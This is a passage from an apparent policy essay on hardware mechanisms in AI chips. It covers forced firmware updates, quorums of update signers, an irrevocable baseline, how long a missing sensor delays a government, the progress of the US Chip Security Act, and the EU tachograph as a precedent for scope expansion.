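They therefore describe a way to force updates. The chip needs a new licence periodically, perhaps every three months, and each licence specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may run. If the licence expires or the firmware is too old, the guarantee processor blocks the chip. The licence can arrive by any channel, so this works even in a data centre with no internet connection. With a three-month licence, an owner could put off an update for three months at most, and an update could shorten that interval because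 it is programmable.

Secure chips also usually have rollback protection, which makes them reject any version older than the one installed. This stops attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw, but it also stops an owner who has accepted stricter rules from going back to an earlier version.

### Who can sign

How much protection owners have against new firmware depends on who can approve it.

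| Arrangement | Who can change the rules on installed chips | Can anyone repair a flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed logic | Nobody | No |
| One signer | Whoever holds the key, usually the manufacturer | Yes, quickly |
| Quorum | Any *k* of *n* signers acting together | Yes, if enough signers agree |
| Quorum with a permanent baseline | The same, but owners can return to the baseline | Yes, except in the baseline |

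Fixed logic puts the rules in the circuit itself or in memory that nobody can rewrite. This gives the strongest protection against a later government, which would have to replace the chips to change the rules. It also makes mistakes permanent. In 2018, security researchers published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let owners run any software they liked, and nobody could fix it in the millions of consoles already sold, though later ones had a corrected chip.

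A similar flaw in a meter could let every owner of that model ignore the limit for as long as the chips lasted. The opposite flaw might be worse, because a counter that wrongly reached its limit could shut down working data centres with no way to restart them. Stolen keys are just as hard to deal with, because Petrie's security blocks have the regulator's public key wired into them. If somebody stole the matching private key, the regulator couldn't make the chips stop accepting it.

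These risks are more acceptable for a small circuit than for a large program. Engineers can examine a counter with a few thousand logic gates thoroughly, and may be able to prove mathematically that it works as intended. They are much less likely to find every mistake in software that traces a model's history across 100,000 chips. Fixed logic therefore suits a totals-only meter much better than it suits a guarantee processor.

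If only one company can sign updates, it can repair flaws quickly, but a government that wants to expand the rules needs to persuade or compel only that company, as the FBI tried to do with Apple.

A quorum makes this harder by requiring signatures from several parties. Petrie and colleagues envision an international body whose members approve only rules that international security requires. If the signers are rival states, no government could add a content rule by itself. But they could still agree to add one, because governments that disagree about almost everything else might all want to stop people from training certain kinds of model, and the developers affected wouldn't have a vote.

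A quorum of signers can also remove the quorum requirement. In Petrie and colleagues' design, each update can change the list of signers and the number of signatures the next update will need. Suppose there are five signers and any three can approve an update. Three of them could sign an update that removes the other two and reduces the requirement to one signature. The chips would accept it because it has the required three signatures. Any one of the remaining signers could then approve later updates alone.

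The designers could require all five signatures for any change to the list, but then one lost key, or one government that collapsed or lost interest, would freeze the list for good. Requiring four would be a compromise. Petrie and colleagues leave the effects of a changeable list to further research, and those effects should be understood before anyone relies on a quorum to guard against scope expansion.

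Forced updates weaken the quorum in another way. Normally a signer who objects to a new rule can protect owners by refusing to sign. But if chips stop working without regular approval, three of the five signers could shut down every chip by withholding their signatures. They could use that threat to get a rule that the other two opposed, or the two could accept a bad rule because it seemed better than no computing.

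Petrie and colleagues also consider a milder form of pressure to update. Updates would be optional, but up-to-date devices could be set not to work with out-of-date ones, or not to send them the most advanced models. They doubt that this would be a strong enough incentive. It might be strong enough for a company that depends on running other people's models.

### A baseline that nobody can revoke

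Petrie and colleagues have a more promising suggestion for owners who fear what the signers might approve. Every chip would permanently accept a return to one minimal set of rules, which would restrict only the size of clusters. They propose this to prevent compulsory updates from gradually imposing more intrusive rules.

If an update required all training data to pass a political test, an owner who objected could load the baseline firmware instead. The chips would then enforce the cluster limit without checking the content of the work. The owner would lose the use of large clusters but wouldn't have to submit to the test.

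For this to work, the part of the chip that decides which firmware to load must always accept the baseline, and no update can be able to change that part. The baseline must also be exempt from rollback protection and from the licence that sets a minimum version. If the baseline needed its own licence, the issuer could disable the chips of anyone who used it.

The baseline restricts how much owners can lose through an update. A laboratory whose cluster was already below the limit would lose nothing. With a limit of 256 chips, a company with 100,000 would have to split them into 391 separate clusters, so it could no longer train a leading model in a reasonable time. It could probably keep serving its existing models if the limit on outside traffic allowed for users' questions and the answers. DeepSeek-R1's weights, for example, would fit in the memory of 17 80-gigabyte H100s, although a working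 service would need some extra memory.

This protects most users without depending on the goodwill of future signers. But nobody can repair a flaw in the baseline, just as nobody can repair one in fixed logic. Updating the newer firmware wouldn't help, since anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw could return to the baseline. Nor would it fix a baseline limit that turns out to be too generous. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then in four years a 256-chip cluster will be able to achieve in a month what would take it more than five years today.

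A regulator would therefore want a low limit from the start, while owners would want a high one, and neither could ask for an adjustment later. That will make the baseline hard to negotiate, but it's still better to negotiate it before the chips exist than after.

Calling the baseline irrevocable also overstates what a chip can guarantee. A government could ban running chips on the baseline and use remote attestation to check compliance. It would at least have to enforce the ban against each owner, and owners could challenge it in court while their chips kept running. And building the baseline into one generation of chips doesn't oblige anyone to include it in the next.

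### How much delay a missing sensor buys

If existing chips lack the sensor, a government that wants a content rule needs a new generation of chips. Ansari uses a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for the mechanism to spread, or five and a half to eight years in all.

The second part of the estimate depends on how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing, because new chips dilute old ones even if nobody throws the old ones away. Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has the extra sensor, and that total installed computing power doubles every *T* years. After *t* years, the share of computing power on chips with the sensor is

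1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*).

| Time since the new chips went on sale | Share with the sensor if the stock doubles every year | Share if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 29% |
| 2 years | 75% | 50% |
| 4 years | 94% | 75% |

If total computing power doubles every year, four years is a fair estimate of the time needed for nearly all of it to have the sensor. But half would have it after one year, or two and a half to five years after development began. Retiring old chips would speed up the change.

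A government may not need to wait even that long, because the largest developers buy new chips first. At the growth rate Ansari reports, frontier training runs become 16 times larger in two years. A company that refused the new chips and kept a cluster just big enough for a leading model would soon fall far behind the frontier. A content rule aimed at frontier developers could therefore start to affect them within months of the new chips going on sale.

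Users who don't need the newest chips can keep their old ones, which will work without the sensor until they wear out and will do more each year as algorithms improve. The missing sensor therefore protects a university laboratory for much longer than it protects a leading AI company. That difference may be good for civil liberties, but a regulator worried about dangerous models will see the old chips as a growing gap in its coverage.

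The delay also matters politically. An American president who ordered the new sensor on the first day of a four-year term might see it cover half of all computing power if development went well, but would leave office before it covered nearly all of it, unless re-elected. Governments sometimes start projects that only their successors will finish, but an official who wants to silence a particular opponent has little reason to wait five years.

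All of this assumes that development starts when the government decides it wants the sensor. If researchers have already designed and tested one before the political argument begins, the delay is 18 months to four years shorter. Supporters of chip mechanisms often advise doing the research early to keep options open, but an awkward consequence is that this shortens the delay. Faster chip design, with or without AI's help, would also shorten development, but would do little to reduce the time needed to manufacture and install the chips.

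There may be no delay if a manufacturer adds the connection for its own reasons, such as debugging or protecting customers' data. Nvidia's chips already contain management processors, which could make a missing sensor in the meter irrelevant. To last, a totals-only rule would have to cover every processor on the chip that can accept an update.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill that sets out a procedure for adding mechanisms to chips over time. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May to stop AI chips from being smuggled. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location-verification mechanism on every advanced chip before export, and on chips already abroad before they are transferred. Companies with export licences would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had gone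 to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

In a second stage, the Secretary of Commerce would have to work with the Defense Department to assess, within a year, which further mechanisms the chips should have. The assessment would have to examine "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If the Secretary found any mechanism appropriate, new chips would have to include it within two years of the assessment. Annual reviews of newly developed mechanisms would follow for several years.

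The bill didn't define workload verification. It might mean checking a company's declared total against an operation counter, or it might mean inspecting the company's training data, and the Secretary would decide which to require. A totals-only design could meet the first requirement but not the second.

The purposes were equally open. Most concerned smuggling and export control compliance, but the list ended with any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate. The only protection for chip owners' information at this stage was an instruction that the Secretary "shall prioritize confidentiality". A law like this would make later expansion much easier to defend, because an official could say that Congress had asked for it from the start.

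The bill also let the department keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. Enforcing a customer rule requires that information, and no limit on the chip's sensors would keep it out of a government database.

Later drafts were softer. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July, extended the first deadline to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves more room for measures outside the chip.

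The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 26 March 2026. The timing helped, because prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro the week before with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That article described a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gave the result as 42 to 0. Either way, the bill had strong support from both parties. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was needed to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military, and then said it was about winning an AI arms race. The aim of winning an arms race could justify much more than a location check.

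In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the committee's version with the original. She has no legal background, but she quotes the relevant clauses, and the differences are clear.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanism | Must verify location | Must help show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | One year |
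| Deadline for assessing further mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| If the Secretary finds one appropriate | "Shall" require it within two years | "May" require it within two years |
| Longest wait for further mechanisms | About three years | About four years |

The committee's version guards better against scope expansion. Checking whether a chip is in a forbidden country reveals less than tracking its location, and according to Rehman, the department could choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip. The Secretary would also not have to add anything more. But the word "may" leaves the decision to whoever holds the office, so until the deadline, a later Secretary could require a mechanism that an earlier one had rejected on principle.

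Rehman thinks the bill is too weak. She wants surprise inspections and faster deadlines. She also wants to make the record of chips and their users compulsory, partly because the record could later help verify a treaty on AI. That may well be a good use for it, but she is already proposing a second purpose for an anti-smuggling register that doesn't exist yet. Her proposal shows how easily people with no bad intentions think of expanding a register's scope.

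The chip industry has opposed the bill on different grounds. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reported. Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, but they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The claim of infeasibility is hard to sustain for location checks, because at the end of November Nvidia decided to make them compulsory for foreign cloud providers. We can infer very little from that decision about workload verification, which is much harder.

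The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises an objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that compulsory location checks could give attackers new ways into the systems that rely on the chips. Petrie and colleagues accept a similar point about guarantee processors, which add complexity and have extensive access to the chip by design. An attacker gains more by taking over a mechanism that can observe more. Security is therefore a reason to let mechanisms observe only totals, and it should appeal even to people who trust every future government.

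In July, senators planned to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two others on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By late August all three were in the Senate's version, and Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep them in the final version.

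On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. If that is right, the Chip Security Act will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text, which would settle whether the Act says "shall" or "may", was still to come.

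### The tachograph

The European tachograph shows how a recorder with limited functions can change over several generations. The device records when lorry and coach drivers are driving and resting, so that inspectors can check that they keep to the limits on driving hours. European law has required it in most heavy vehicles since the 1970s. The original version recorded speed, distance and time as lines on a paper disc, and could not record the vehicle's location.

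| Version | Law adopted | Compulsory in new vehicles | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | September 1998 | May 2006 | Electronic records and a personal card for each driver, who enters the country where each day's work starts and ends |
| Smart | February 2014 | June 2019 | Satellite position at the start and end of the day and after every three hours of driving; a radio link that roadside officers can read as a vehicle passes |
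| Smart, version 2 | July 2020 | August 2023 | Automatic records of border crossings; position when the driver loads or unloads |

The permitted uses of the data grew along with the sensors. Under the 2014 regulation, authorities could process drivers' personal data only to check compliance with the tachograph rules and the rules on driving hours. The 2020 amendment added several other laws, including the limits on cabotage (domestic haulage by foreign lorries) and the rules on pay and conditions for drivers working temporarily in another country. Both are much easier to enforce with a record of border crossings than with a paper disc showing hours and speed, which was nearly useless for this purpose.

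The European Union did all this openly, through published laws that governments and hauliers fought over for years, so it is hard to call it function creep in Koops's sense. But the scope still expanded, because a device first used to measure drivers' hours now helps determine which country's wage rules apply to them.

The missing sensor did slow the expansion of what tachographs could observe. The digital version became compulsory in new vehicles about seven and a half years after its law was adopted, and the first smart version took more than five years. The next version took only three. By then the tachograph already had a satellite receiver, so regulators were asking for more from a sensor that was already there. This supports leaving a sensor out altogether instead of including it and promising to limit its use.

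The comparison is imperfect because the first tachographs lacked satellite positioning only because civilian satellite navigation didn't exist, not because anyone left it out to protect drivers. In Surden's terms, the limit was latent, and it disappeared when the technology arrived. If a later government proposed changing a deliberate totals-only rule, its defenders could point to that earlier choice, but the history of the tachograph can't show how much that would help.

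Regulators also required new tachographs in lorries already on the road. For vehicles used in international transport, operators had to replace older tachographs by the end of 2024 and first-generation smart ones by August 2025, when many of the lorries with the first smart version were barely six years old. In July 2026 the requirement spread to vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders, which had never needed a tachograph before.

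Such a quick refit was possible because a tachograph is a separate unit that a workshop can swap without touching the engine. To upgrade a meter inside an AI chip, a data centre would have to replace the processor, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, and factories couldn't keep up if a government ordered this for every chip at once. If the meters were in boxes beside the chips or in the network equipment, a government could have them replaced in a year or two, as with the tachograph. Outside meters are easier for owners to inspect, but they are also much easier for a later government to upgrade.
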